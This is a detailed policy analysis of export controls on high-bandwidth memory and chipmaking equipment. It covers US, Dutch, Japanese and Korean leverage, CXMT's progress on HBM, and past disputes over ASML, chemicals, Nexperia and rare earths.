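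The United States and its allies have turned to parallel national export-control lists. The Asia Business Daily's *After the US, Japan and the Netherlands Set Advanced Technology Export Barriers* reports that the Netherlands amended its own controls on advanced chipmaking equipment and that Japan planned to expand its list of "important controlled technologies" to 15. Bilateral deals, such as the Dutch agreement to restrict ASML's exports, cover some of what the lists leave out. The US-led Pax Silica group also brings allies together on AI supply chains.

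The December 2024 rule rewards countries that adopt such controls by letting companies there sell certain chipmaking equipment to China under their own government's rules, without a US licence. The Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China* counted 33 exempt countries, including Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea. Adding South Korea would not have helped SK hynix sell HBM, though, because the exemption covers only equipment and no ally has an equivalent one for memory.

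A bill before Congress would put much more pressure on the exempt countries. Members of both parties introduced the U.S. Congress' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), known as the MATCH Act, in the House in April. It would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China. If an ally did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend US controls to equipment from that country, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an endorsement from an advocacy group, describes this as jurisdiction over all allied tools built with American technology. The executive branch can already threaten allies with this step and then negotiate, but the bill would take away much of its discretion.

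The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026), and supporters later tied it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip-control bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the MATCH Act too broad and has said it might be delayed until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

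The Dutch government has promised to do everything it can to stop the U.S. chip export control bill. Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue, and the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands would not let others dictate its policy. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Although ASML is the world's only maker of EUV machines, the Netherlands is struggling to keep control over where the company sells. South Korea has a weaker monopoly and could face the same problem.

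### Gaps and enforcement

After December 2024, Chinese companies kept getting HBM and the equipment to make it. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, AI Frontiers, February 2026) traces this to several weaknesses in the export controls.

The US rule took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies did not have to comply with its control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until 31 December. Samsung legally sold 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese buyers that month. Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million, also legally, during nine months in which the US government signalled that controls were coming. At eight stacks per chip, the combined 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators.

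The controls on equipment also have gaps. The exemptions leave Japan and the Netherlands largely free to set their own rules, and informal agreements with both countries still allow sales of older lithography machines to China. Chinese chipmakers can get finer patterns from these machines by exposing each layer several times, although this is slower and causes more defects. The controls also left out the tools for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder bumps and will probably be important for taller stacks.

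Allied lobbying also weakened the controls. BIS did not put CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, on its Entity List of companies that exporters need a special licence to supply. AI Frontiers attributes this to pressure from Japan on behalf of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, which gets 45% of its revenue from China. This is some evidence that an ally important to the supply chain can change American policy. But Japan won only an exception to a US restriction, a much smaller concession than a say over American AI.

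AI chip smuggling appears to be widespread, and the high value of foreign HBM gives smugglers a strong incentive to trade in it too. Grunewald and Akula recommend rewarding whistleblowers and increasing BIS's budget by 60% to $303 million, which implies a starting budget of about $190 million.

Washington has since acted on some of this:

- The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS made it public, which left much less time for stockpiling. Data centres that already served Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence.
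- The MATCH Act would deal with allied equipment and servicing, if it passes.
- The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved a whistleblower programme, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*.

Trade talks with China have pushed the United States towards looser controls. In November 2025 BIS suspended a rule that extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, with the suspension set to last until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS had also considered adding CXMT to the Entity List in 2025 but appeared to drop the idea. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written before the November rule, noted that the government had not substantially updated its chip controls since December 2024. American control over Korean memory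 sales therefore depends on American politics as well as law, and a deal with Beijing could loosen it without South Korea's agreement.

### Does the United States hold the switch?

*Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), a briefing by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes the FDPR as forcing "de facto compliance by other nations". This is accurate for sales to China. When the HBM control came out, South Korea's trade ministry said companies could limit the damage by switching to export methods the US rules allowed. Chinese buyers then largely disappeared from the market. Seoul could block a sale that Washington permits, but Samsung and SK hynix would face US penalties for making a forbidden sale, even if Seoul encouraged it.

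Sales to American companies are different, because the FDPR can only forbid a sale. It gives BIS no power to make SK hynix deliver memory to Nvidia.

| Transaction | What Washington can do | What Seoul can do |
|---|---|---|
| Loose HBM to a Chinese company | Refuse a licence, which is its default | Add its own refusal |
| Loose HBM to TSMC for an American accelerator | Allow it, as now, or start requiring a licence | Restrict it, on uncertain legal grounds |
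| Finished accelerator with Korean HBM to China | Decide case by case for some models | Very little |
| Memory know-how to a plant in the United States | Offer subsidies | Require approval, if it is a national core technology |

The United States can keep memory chips from China, but it does not control whether American companies get them. American companies' supply matters more for South Korea's leverage over frontier AI.

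If Seoul did stop sales, BIS could respond by requiring a licence for Korean HBM to every other destination. South Korea would lose little, since American chip designers already buy nearly all of the HBM. The most obvious source of effective pressure would be American control over the machines, spare parts and servicing that Korean memory factories need.

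## Can China make its own high-bandwidth memory?

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), has probably started mass-producing HBM3E, one generation behind the HBM4 that Samsung and SK hynix now sell. Most of the HBM3E it makes still fails, and in 2027 it will supply only a fraction of the HBM that Chinese chip designers need.

CXMT's progress matters to both the United States and South Korea. American controls on Korean memory can hold back Chinese AI only until China has enough memory of its own. China would be South Korea's main alternative to American customers if Washington ever allowed the sales, but that option loses value as Chinese supply grows.

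### Has mass production begun?

Press reports from late 2026 appear to conflict. In September, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities. According to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, Reuters cited two people on 28 October who put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30%, one of whom expected limited production within two months. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

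*長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026) compares two banks' estimates of CXMT's HBM yield. On 3 December, Nomura put the yield after final testing at about 25%. On 5 December, Morgan Stanley wrote that CXMT had entered mass production in November with a yield of about 40%.

The late-November and early-December accounts can both be right. Turning a wafer into a finished stack takes about six months, so wafers CXMT started in November would not become HBM in volume until well into 2027.

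The two banks' yield estimates may also be closer than they look. *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimated in June that about 35% of CXMT's dies for eight-layer HBM3 passed testing on the wafer, and that 70% of the stacks built from them worked. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25%. If Morgan Stanley's 40% covered only the wafer stage, the same 70% for stacking would give an overall yield of 28%, close to Nomura's figure. That assumption about Morgan Stanley's figure is a guess, and all the numbers come from analysts or anonymous sources. CXMT's share prospectus did not mention HBM.

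CXMT has sent samples to several Chinese designers of AI chips, but its known customers are still testing them. *턱밑까지 쫓아온 中 메모리···HBM 세대 격차 한 단계, 기술 격차는 3년* (신, 2026) reports that Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the samples with their processors, and that the first Chinese accelerators with CXMT's HBM3E could go on sale in 2027.

Hess (2026) points out in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* that starting production at such yields makes sense only because China is so short of memory. At a 25% yield, CXMT uses 2.8 times as much material per good stack as a factory with SK hynix's 70% yield. But Chinese companies that get foreign HBM through unofficial channels can pay several times the normal price, so even expensive domestic memory may find buyers.

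CXMT could still earn more from ordinary DRAM than from HBM. Ordinary DRAM made up nearly all its sales in early 2026, when its operating margin was about 70%. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push the company towards HBM anyway. State investors own well over 30% of CXMT and supported it through almost a decade of losses.

### How many accelerators could it supply?

Morgan Stanley estimates that China's HBM3E output in 2027 will be enough for about 800,000 accelerators. It also expects more than 80% of the AI chips China ships that year to lack domestic HBM, which implies total shipments of over 4 million.

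A rough calculation from other sources gives a similar result:

1. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's capacity for HBM to grow from about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Allowing six months for production, the stacks finished in 2027 come from wafers started between mid-2026 and mid-2027. If capacity grows steadily, that is about 360,000 wafers.
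2. A 16-gigabit die takes up about 100 square millimetres at the density of SK hynix's HBM3. About 640 of them fit on a wafer.
3. With an overall yield of 25% and eight dies per stack, each wafer gives 20 good stacks, or 7.2 million in total.
4. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough for 900,000.

A 40% yield would raise the estimate to about 1.4 million, while twelve-layer stacks at a 25% yield would lower it to 600,000. The calculation ignores losses when packaging firms attach the memory to processors. AI Frontiers assumes that 30% of accelerators fail at that stage. In February, it forecast that Chinese memory output in 2026 would support about 600,000 accelerators. That now looks much too high, because CXMT was still sending out samples that year.

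Even 800,000 accelerators would be a small addition to the world's computing power. If the stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will increase by about 83 million in 2027. The 800,000 Chinese accelerators with domestic memory would make up about 1% of that increase, assuming each matched an H100.

Epoch AI similarly estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028 using only Chinese HBM. Even with stockpiled and smuggled HBM and slower kinds of memory, Huawei would produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow by 2030, when Huawei's weaker processors would become the main limit.

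### What is the Chinese market worth to South Korea?

Chinese designers would therefore buy a lot of Korean memory if they could. On Morgan Stanley's figures, at least 3.2 million of China's accelerators will have no domestic HBM in 2027. At eight stacks each, they would need about 26 million.

Epoch AI estimates that Samsung sold China 7 million stacks for $1.4 billion in December 2024, or $200 each. At that price the whole Chinese shortfall would be worth about $5 billion, and at three times that price about $15 billion. Bernstein estimates the two Korean firms' HBM revenue at $16.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

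The extra profit would be smaller still, because Samsung and SK hynix have no spare HBM. Each stack they sold to China would be one they could not sell to an American customer, so they would gain only the difference in price.

HBM is worth far more to China than the price it would pay. Chinese negotiators have asked the United States to relax its HBM controls but have not asked for lithography machines or access to TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The United States therefore has more to lose from Korean HBM sales to China than South Korea has to gain. The possibility of such sales gives South Korea some leverage with Washington, but making them would break US export rules, and the leverage will shrink as CXMT's yields rise.

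### The stockpile and Huawei's own memory

Huawei has depended mainly on Samsung's memory, most of which it bought before the controls took effect. The Decoder cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that 11.4 million of the 13 million stockpiled stacks came from Samsung. The whole stockpile was about twice what CXMT can be expected to make in 2027.

SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already identified HBM as the bottleneck for Huawei's Ascend accelerators that September. The stockpile may have lasted somewhat longer, since Epoch AI still includes foreign stocks in Huawei's supply for 2026. Either way, it covered much of the period between the US controls of December 2024 and the start of CXMT's production almost two years later.

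Huawei announced its own "proprietary" HBM in September 2025. Downing reports that by November 2026 Huawei was shipping it without naming its source. AI Frontiers suggested that either CXMT or Huawei itself, with partners, might make most of it. Wang and colleagues also link it to CXMT, and say Huawei and CXMT are designing custom HBM that departs from the industry standard to get more bandwidth.

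If no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume in November, Huawei must have been shipping small quantities, using a supplier that outsiders had missed, or relying on foreign dies. If the dies were foreign, Huawei-branded HBM would be little evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

### What still stands in the way?

CXMT's difficulties begin with the DRAM itself. It has no EUV lithography machines, so it must use repeated exposures on older machines, which cause more defects. Wang and colleagues suspect that yields on its main process are still below the 85 to 90% typical of a mature process. CXMT can also make its next generation of DRAM without EUV, as Micron showed with its own version, but production will be harder.

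Vertical wiring makes an HBM die about 1.85 times as large as an ordinary die of the same capacity, on SK hynix's figures, so it is more likely to contain one of these defects. If defects are scattered at random, a process that gets 85% good ordinary dies would get 74% good HBM dies (0.85 to the power 1.85), and one that gets 60% would get only 39%. Memory makers can repair some faults with spare cells, so the actual losses are smaller, but the company with the weaker process still loses more.

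The next step is stacking, where heat and pressure can crack or bend the thinned dies. Wang and colleagues call this the main obstacle, although by their own estimates CXMT loses more dies on the wafer than in the stack. Stacking could cause a larger share of the losses as stacks grow taller. If a 70% yield for eight layers reflects only bonding failures, each layer succeeds about 95.6% of the time, and a twelve-layer stack would yield 59%. The overall yield would drop from 25% to about 20%.

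Good testing can limit the damage by keeping bad dies out of the stack. If 2% of the dies that pass the first test were faulty, about 15% of eight-layer stacks and 22% of twelve-layer stacks would contain at least one faulty die. CXMT has to find these faults before it adds the other dies, or it wastes those too. It has sent customers a standard design and an updated one meant to improve yields.

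Packaging the finished stacks should be easier, because export controls cover less of the equipment and China has large packaging companies. CXMT works with one of them, Tongfu Microelectronics. Another, JCET, has shown a package for HBM3E with 960 GB/s of bandwidth per stack, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*. CXMT's own stacking and packaging plant in Shanghai, which costs 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion), has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

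Equipment could become the hardest limit to overcome. CXMT relies on lithography machines from ASML and other tools from American and Japanese companies, many of which it bought in advance. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that CXMT has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. After that, it would struggle to expand or move to newer generations. The MATCH Act would push allies to ban servicing of the machines, and such a ban could also reduce the output of those CXMT already has.

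### How far behind is CXMT?

How far China trails Korea depends on the measure. At the start of 2026, CXMT was still making HBM2, which Korean companies first produced in 2016. It had planned to make HBM3 next, but that project slipped to the second half of the year, and by June, Wang and colleagues thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3.

| CXMT's product | When CXMT made it | When the Korean equivalent appeared | Gap |
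|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | Still in production in early 2026 | 2016 | 10 years |
| HBM3E, judged by its name | November 2026 | 2024 | 2 years |
| HBM3E, judged by its performance | November 2026 | 2022 | 4 years |

The last row reflects tests in which CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's older HBM3, according to one of Reuters' sources. A four-year lag also fits 신's report that the Korean industry considers CXMT three to five years behind in production technology.

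CXMT may still catch up quickly despite a poor start. Morgan Stanley expects it to aim for a yield of 50 to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly also had low yields, of 10 to 20%, when they began making HBM3E in 2024 (장, 2026, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*), although neither company publishes such figures.

It also has plenty of ordinary DRAM production that it could convert to HBM. Wang and colleagues put its total capacity at about 350,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, not far below Micron's 385,000. They expect it to devote 100,000 a month to HBM in 2028, which would give it 12% of the world's HBM wafers. Its share of working stacks would be about 7% if its yield were 40% and everyone else's were 70%.

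### Chinese patents in Korean flash memory

Korean companies have started to depend on Chinese technology for flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly licensed a method called Xtacking from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's main flash maker. With Xtacking, a manufacturer builds the storage cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then bonds the two. The Korean companies want to use it for flash chips with 300 to 400 layers of cells.

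China is considering a draft rule that would require companies to get a licence from Beijing to export wafer-bonding technology for such chips, according to *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026). The rule also covers DRAM but not finished chips or storage drives.

Beijing could use the rule to delay the Korean companies' next flash products or demand something in return for a licence. Its power would be limited because patents are public, and Samsung and SK hynix already know how the method works in principle. If Beijing refused, they would lose the legal right to use the method and any unpublished know-how that came with the licence. They could then try to design around the patents, or use the method anyway and risk lawsuits.

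The rule would have little immediate effect on HBM, because Korean companies make it with their own methods. It could matter more if those companies needed Chinese bonding patents for taller HBM stacks. Together with the Korean memory plants in China, the rule gives Beijing a way to retaliate if South Korea tightens its own controls on memory.

### Did export controls slow China or speed it up?

AI Frontiers argues that the controls are working, but that gaps in them are letting China catch up. It recommends that the United States put CXMT on the Entity List and stop sales of the tools needed for future HBM. The shortage supports the claim that the controls hurt China. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose, and Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations.

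The opposing view is that the controls gave CXMT a market it could not have won on its own. In June, Wang and colleagues believed that Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM3 if they could get it. CXMT could also earn more from ordinary DRAM. Without the controls, designers would have had little reason to buy CXMT's HBM, and CXMT would have had little commercial reason to make it.

But the controls are not the only cause of CXMT's progress. The city of Hefei helped found the company in 2016, eight years before the HBM controls, and paid for about 80% of the first phase. CXMT also built on patents from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and hired engineers from abroad. South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it. Even without the controls, the worldwide shortage would have given China a reason to make its own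 HBM.

So far, the controls have deprived China of much more memory than they have helped it produce. Samsung's shipments to China in December 2024 alone were roughly as large as CXMT's likely output for all of 2027. Buyers were stockpiling, so the comparison overstates normal trade, but the gap would still be wide if ordinary monthly sales were only a fraction of December's.

The effect of the export controls after 2028 is harder to predict because the two kinds of control work against each other. The ban on selling HBM to China encourages Chinese companies to buy from CXMT, while the limits on equipment restrict how much CXMT can make. If CXMT's stock of tools runs out in 2027, it can reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month only with Chinese-made tools or more imports. Many of those imports would come from Japan and the Netherlands, which may therefore have more influence than South Korea over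 how long China needs foreign memory.

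## What happened when states used chip supplies as a threat?

The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, yet between 2022 and 2024 the Dutch government adopted the export controls Washington wanted. China did better in 2025, when its restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, got Washington to drop one export control and suspend another. Two other disputes show how threats over chip supplies work. Japan tightened controls on chemicals for South Korean chipmakers in 2019, and China stopped exports from the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia in 2025.

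### The Netherlands and ASML

The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop selling China immersion lithography machines, which are less precise than extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines but can still make chips down to the 7-nanometre generation. The Dutch had already stopped EUV exports to China under American pressure. Innovation Origins, a Dutch technology news site, quotes the China specialist Sanne van der Lugt as saying that the EUV agreement allowed sales of immersion machines to continue. If so, giving up EUV exports protected those sales for only about four years.

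In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, the essay that proposed the three conditions for leverage, Dylan Rogers describes how the rules developed. The rules sort ASML's machines by overlay, a measure of how far each new pattern is out of line with the one below, so a lower figure is better.

| Date | Government | Step |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Restricts 11 types of American chipmaking equipment for China and asks allies to do the same |
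| January 2023 | Both | President Biden raises the issue with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte; the two sides reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less |
| October 2023 | United States | Requires US licences for Dutch machines between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, if they are going to advanced Chinese factories |
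| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for that second group, so the US requirement no longer applies |
| December 2024 | United States | Uses the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to control re-exports of ASML machines from third countries |

In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over certain machines built in the Netherlands by cutting their de minimis allowance for American parts to zero. The Dutch regained licensing authority over these machines 11 months later by adopting the same restriction.

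Japan was also part of the January 2023 deal. Rogowsky (2026), in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, describes it as a "mutual understanding" whose terms the three governments chose not to publicise. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* points out that some changes, such as an instruction to refuse licences that officials used to decide case by case, might never appear in a published rule. Outsiders therefore can't fully compare what Washington asked for with what it got.

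Rogers spent a few weeks researching whether ASML had given the Dutch any leverage and interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials who had been involved. Rogers asked them whether the Netherlands would have introduced its export controls on the same timeline without American pressure, and coded their answers. Rogers also searched the transcripts for reasons Washington had not used the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) sooner.

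The interviews suggest that the Dutch would not have acted on their own when they did. One former US official said they acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The controls were also expensive. China accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion machine sales in 2024, and the company spent €16 billion that year on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

### Did ASML's monopoly buy the Dutch anything?

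Rogers first makes the case that it did. The United States restricted its own companies before the Dutch agreed to anything. The October 2022 controls put American equipment makers at a disadvantage, especially Lam Research. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that Chinese chipmakers were using American etching and deposition tools to make up for their lack of EUV machines. Alan Estevez, then the senior Commerce Department official for export controls, called the American measures a "down payment".

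Rogers answers that Washington would not have introduced these controls unless it expected them to hold back Chinese chipmaking. That is probably right, but it does not rule out some Dutch influence. The United States may have wanted the controls anyway but introduced them early to win the Dutch over.

The Dutch also moved slowly. They issued their first rule five months after the deal, and in September 2023 the government granted licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of the company's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

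According to Rogers, the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, so the delay was not a Dutch victory. American officials had not expected the extra licences, and the Netherlands revoked some of them in January 2024 after Washington complained. The number of machines surprised even the Dutch government. The delay earned ASML a lot of money, but it is weak evidence of the state's bargaining power.

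The American rule of October 2023 took control of the decision away from the Dutch. That loss of control let them tell Beijing that Washington had left them no choice, which may have spared them some Chinese retaliation.

American officials could have used the FDPR from the start. One called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to repair its alliances, and partly because they feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former US officials cited the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason for the delay. Several thought in hindsight that they should have moved faster or pushed harder.

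ASML's supply chain helps explain why they were not worried. The company makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the light sources in San Diego, and it has a large research site in Connecticut. If the Dutch had stopped deliveries, the United States could have responded by cutting off ASML's supply of American parts. One interviewee said it was hard to see the Dutch winning such an exchange.

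### How far the ASML evidence goes

The officials were recalling a single negotiation, and they have some reason to remember their restraint as loyalty to allies rather than caution. They also knew by then how many machines China had bought in late 2023, which makes it easy to say they should have acted sooner.

The Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American companies or their suppliers. The interviews therefore show that the possibility that they might did not worry American officials, but they can't show how those officials would have responded to an explicit threat. Officials did worry about one allied response, that companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. But that would have taken years, and it is a weaker form of pressure than a halt in deliveries.

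The Biden administration's friendly approach to allies makes the result harder to apply elsewhere. The administration gave the Dutch time that a less friendly government might not have given them. Its approach may also have made retaliation seem unlikely, because neither side expected the dispute to go that far.

The dispute over the MATCH Act, a bill that would force allies to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, is a partial test under a different president. The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). By June, Dutch ministers had travelled to Washington twice in a short period to discuss it, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* notes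 that the Dutch sent a delegation to lobby against the bill but applied no pressure of their own.

The bill may still fail, and the Dutch may get some of the credit. But their behaviour fits Rogers's account. Much more is at stake than in 2023 and the US government is less accommodating, yet they have argued, lobbied and looked for European support without threatening to withhold ASML's machines.

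### Japan's controls on chemicals for South Korea

In July 2019 Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed:

- photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography
- hydrogen fluoride, for etching and cleaning wafers
- fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic

Japanese exporters had been able to cover many shipments with one bulk licence. Now they had to apply for each contract separately, and officials could refuse.

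Japan cited national security and said it had found problems with how South Korea handled sensitive goods. But the decision came months after South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans forced to work for them during the Second World War. In *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, Kim (2024) treats the controls as an attempt to settle that dispute in Japan's favour. South Korea retaliated by removing Japan from its own list of preferred trading partners, complaining to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and announcing that it would not renew a military intelligence agreement.

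Kim reports that Japan never actually banned any shipments. Trade changed anyway, and it changed differently for each chemical:

| Chemical | Japan's share of Korean imports before July 2019 | Imports from Japan in July 2019 | Average from July 2019 to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | 94% | +92% | +10% |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | +9% | −17% |
| Hydrogen fluoride | 43% | −82% | −88% |

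The last two columns compare the value of imports with the monthly average for the 18 months before the controls.

Kim explains the pattern with a model in which the risk of a refusal encouraged companies to stockpile, while the extra paperwork encouraged them to buy elsewhere. They stockpiled photoresist because Japan supplied almost all of it, and they switched away from Japanese hydrogen fluoride because they already had other suppliers. Korean companies seem to have done the same with some materials that Japan had not restricted, in case it extended the controls.

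In *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, Makioka and Zhang (2024) estimate how much of the change the controls caused. They compare Japan's exports of the three chemicals to South Korea with its exports of the same chemicals to other countries and of similar products to South Korea. This removes general shocks, such as a fall in world demand for chips. Their coefficient for hydrogen fluoride in the third quarter of 2019 is −3.44 on a logarithmic scale, which implies that exports were 96.8% lower than they would otherwise have been (*e*^−3.44 ≈ 0.032). They found little change for the other two chemicals, perhaps because the controls covered only a small part of each product category.

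The two studies disagree about whether South Korea replaced Japanese photoresist. Makioka and Zhang find that imports from Belgium rose more than tenfold in value, and call this a successful substitution. Kim notes that the Belgian supplier belonged to the Japanese company JSR, and that Japan's own photoresist exports to Belgium rose at the same time. Samsung bought six to ten months' worth of photoresist from this supplier. Kim's reading is more convincing, because Samsung had found a way around Japan's licensing system but still depended on a Japanese company.

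South Korean chip production held up well. ETNews, a Korean technology newspaper, reported no setback to production at Samsung or SK hynix in the first 100 days of the controls. A year after the controls began, Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* reached a similar conclusion. Makioka and Zhang find that the quantity of chips South Korea exported fell in the last quarter of 2019, but they call the result inconclusive because the world memory market was in a slump.

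Makioka and Zhang also find that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6% in the third quarter of 2019, and suggest that chipmakers postponed purchases because they lacked chemicals. This is doubtful because chipmakers buy less equipment in a slump anyway, and an earlier version of the research put the fall at only 54.7%.

The South Korean government responded with 7.8 trillion won (about $6 billion) over seven years for domestic production of strategic goods, including the three chemicals. *Firm Responses to Export Controls* (Baek, Hayakawa and Park, 2026) studied listed Korean companies that could make the restricted materials. These companies built more production capacity and sold more but did not increase their research spending. Evidently, they already knew how to make the materials and had lacked a reason to make more.

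The dispute ended in March 2023. South Korea announced that a Korean foundation, rather than Japanese companies, would compensate the forced labourers. Japan then agreed to lift the restrictions, which had lasted 44 months, and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint in return, according to *Japan to lift restrictions on export of 3 chip components to Korea* (2023), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. On 23 March Japan's trade ministry put all three chemicals back under bulk licences.

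Japan therefore got much of what it wanted on compensation, but the export controls probably had little to do with it. South Korea held out for more than three years, and by 2023 its factories had adapted. Its position changed after President Yoon Suk Yeol, who wanted better relations with Japan, took office in 2022. Takenaka (2023), reporting for Reuters, linked the reconciliation to North Korean missile launches and China's growing assertiveness. The controls did let Japan offer to lift them in exchange for South Korea dropping its WTO complaint, but South Korea had made that complaint because of the controls.

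### Nexperia and the carmakers

Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. It is based in the Netherlands but is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, and it packages many of its chips in Dongguan, China. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List of restricted companies in late 2024. On 29 September 2025 it extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, so they then applied to Nexperia too.

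The next day the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a law it had never used before. The Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cited serious governance failings and a risk to European supplies. The order let the economy minister block or reverse company decisions. Separately, an Amsterdam court suspended the company's Chinese chief executive and placed almost all its shares under a trustee's control.

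China wanted the Netherlands to undo this and within days stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia's European operation in turn stopped supplying the Chinese one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nexperia's standoff puts a core part of the chip supply chain under strain*. Each half needed the other because the European factories made silicon that the Chinese plants packaged.

Carmakers quickly ran short of chips. *China calls on Netherlands to correct ‘mistake’ over chipmaker Nexperia*, a news report, says that Honda and Nissan cut production. Nexperia's chips are not hard to make, and other companies make similar ones. But a carmaker has to test and approve a new part before using it, and a missing chip worth a few cents can stop an assembly line.

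China began to relax the ban in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met. On 19 November, the Dutch government suspended its order, 50 days after intervening. Saha (2025), in *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia*, reports that the suspension followed talks with China, and that Nexperia still needed more cooperation from its Chinese units to restore full supply.

China got only part of what it wanted. The court's measures stayed in place, and in January 2026 Beijing was still telling the Netherlands to correct its "mistakes". Nexperia has split further since then. In November 2026 it sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, alleging that they had set up a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Less than two weeks later, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*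 (Yicai Global, 2026) reported that Wingtech's shares had lost more than 70% of their value that year.

The Dutch had legal authority over Nexperia's headquarters, but this helped them little while China controlled the plants that finished the chips. They were also caught between two larger powers, since American rules helped start the dispute and a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents did much to calm it.

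### China's rare-earth controls

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licences to export seven of them. They include dysprosium and terbium, which go into the high-performance magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software to China. In July it dropped those restrictions after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American companies, according to Rogowsky. Of all these disputes, this one provides the clearest evidence that a threat to supply can change American export policy, because Washington gave up a specific control in exchange for renewed deliveries.

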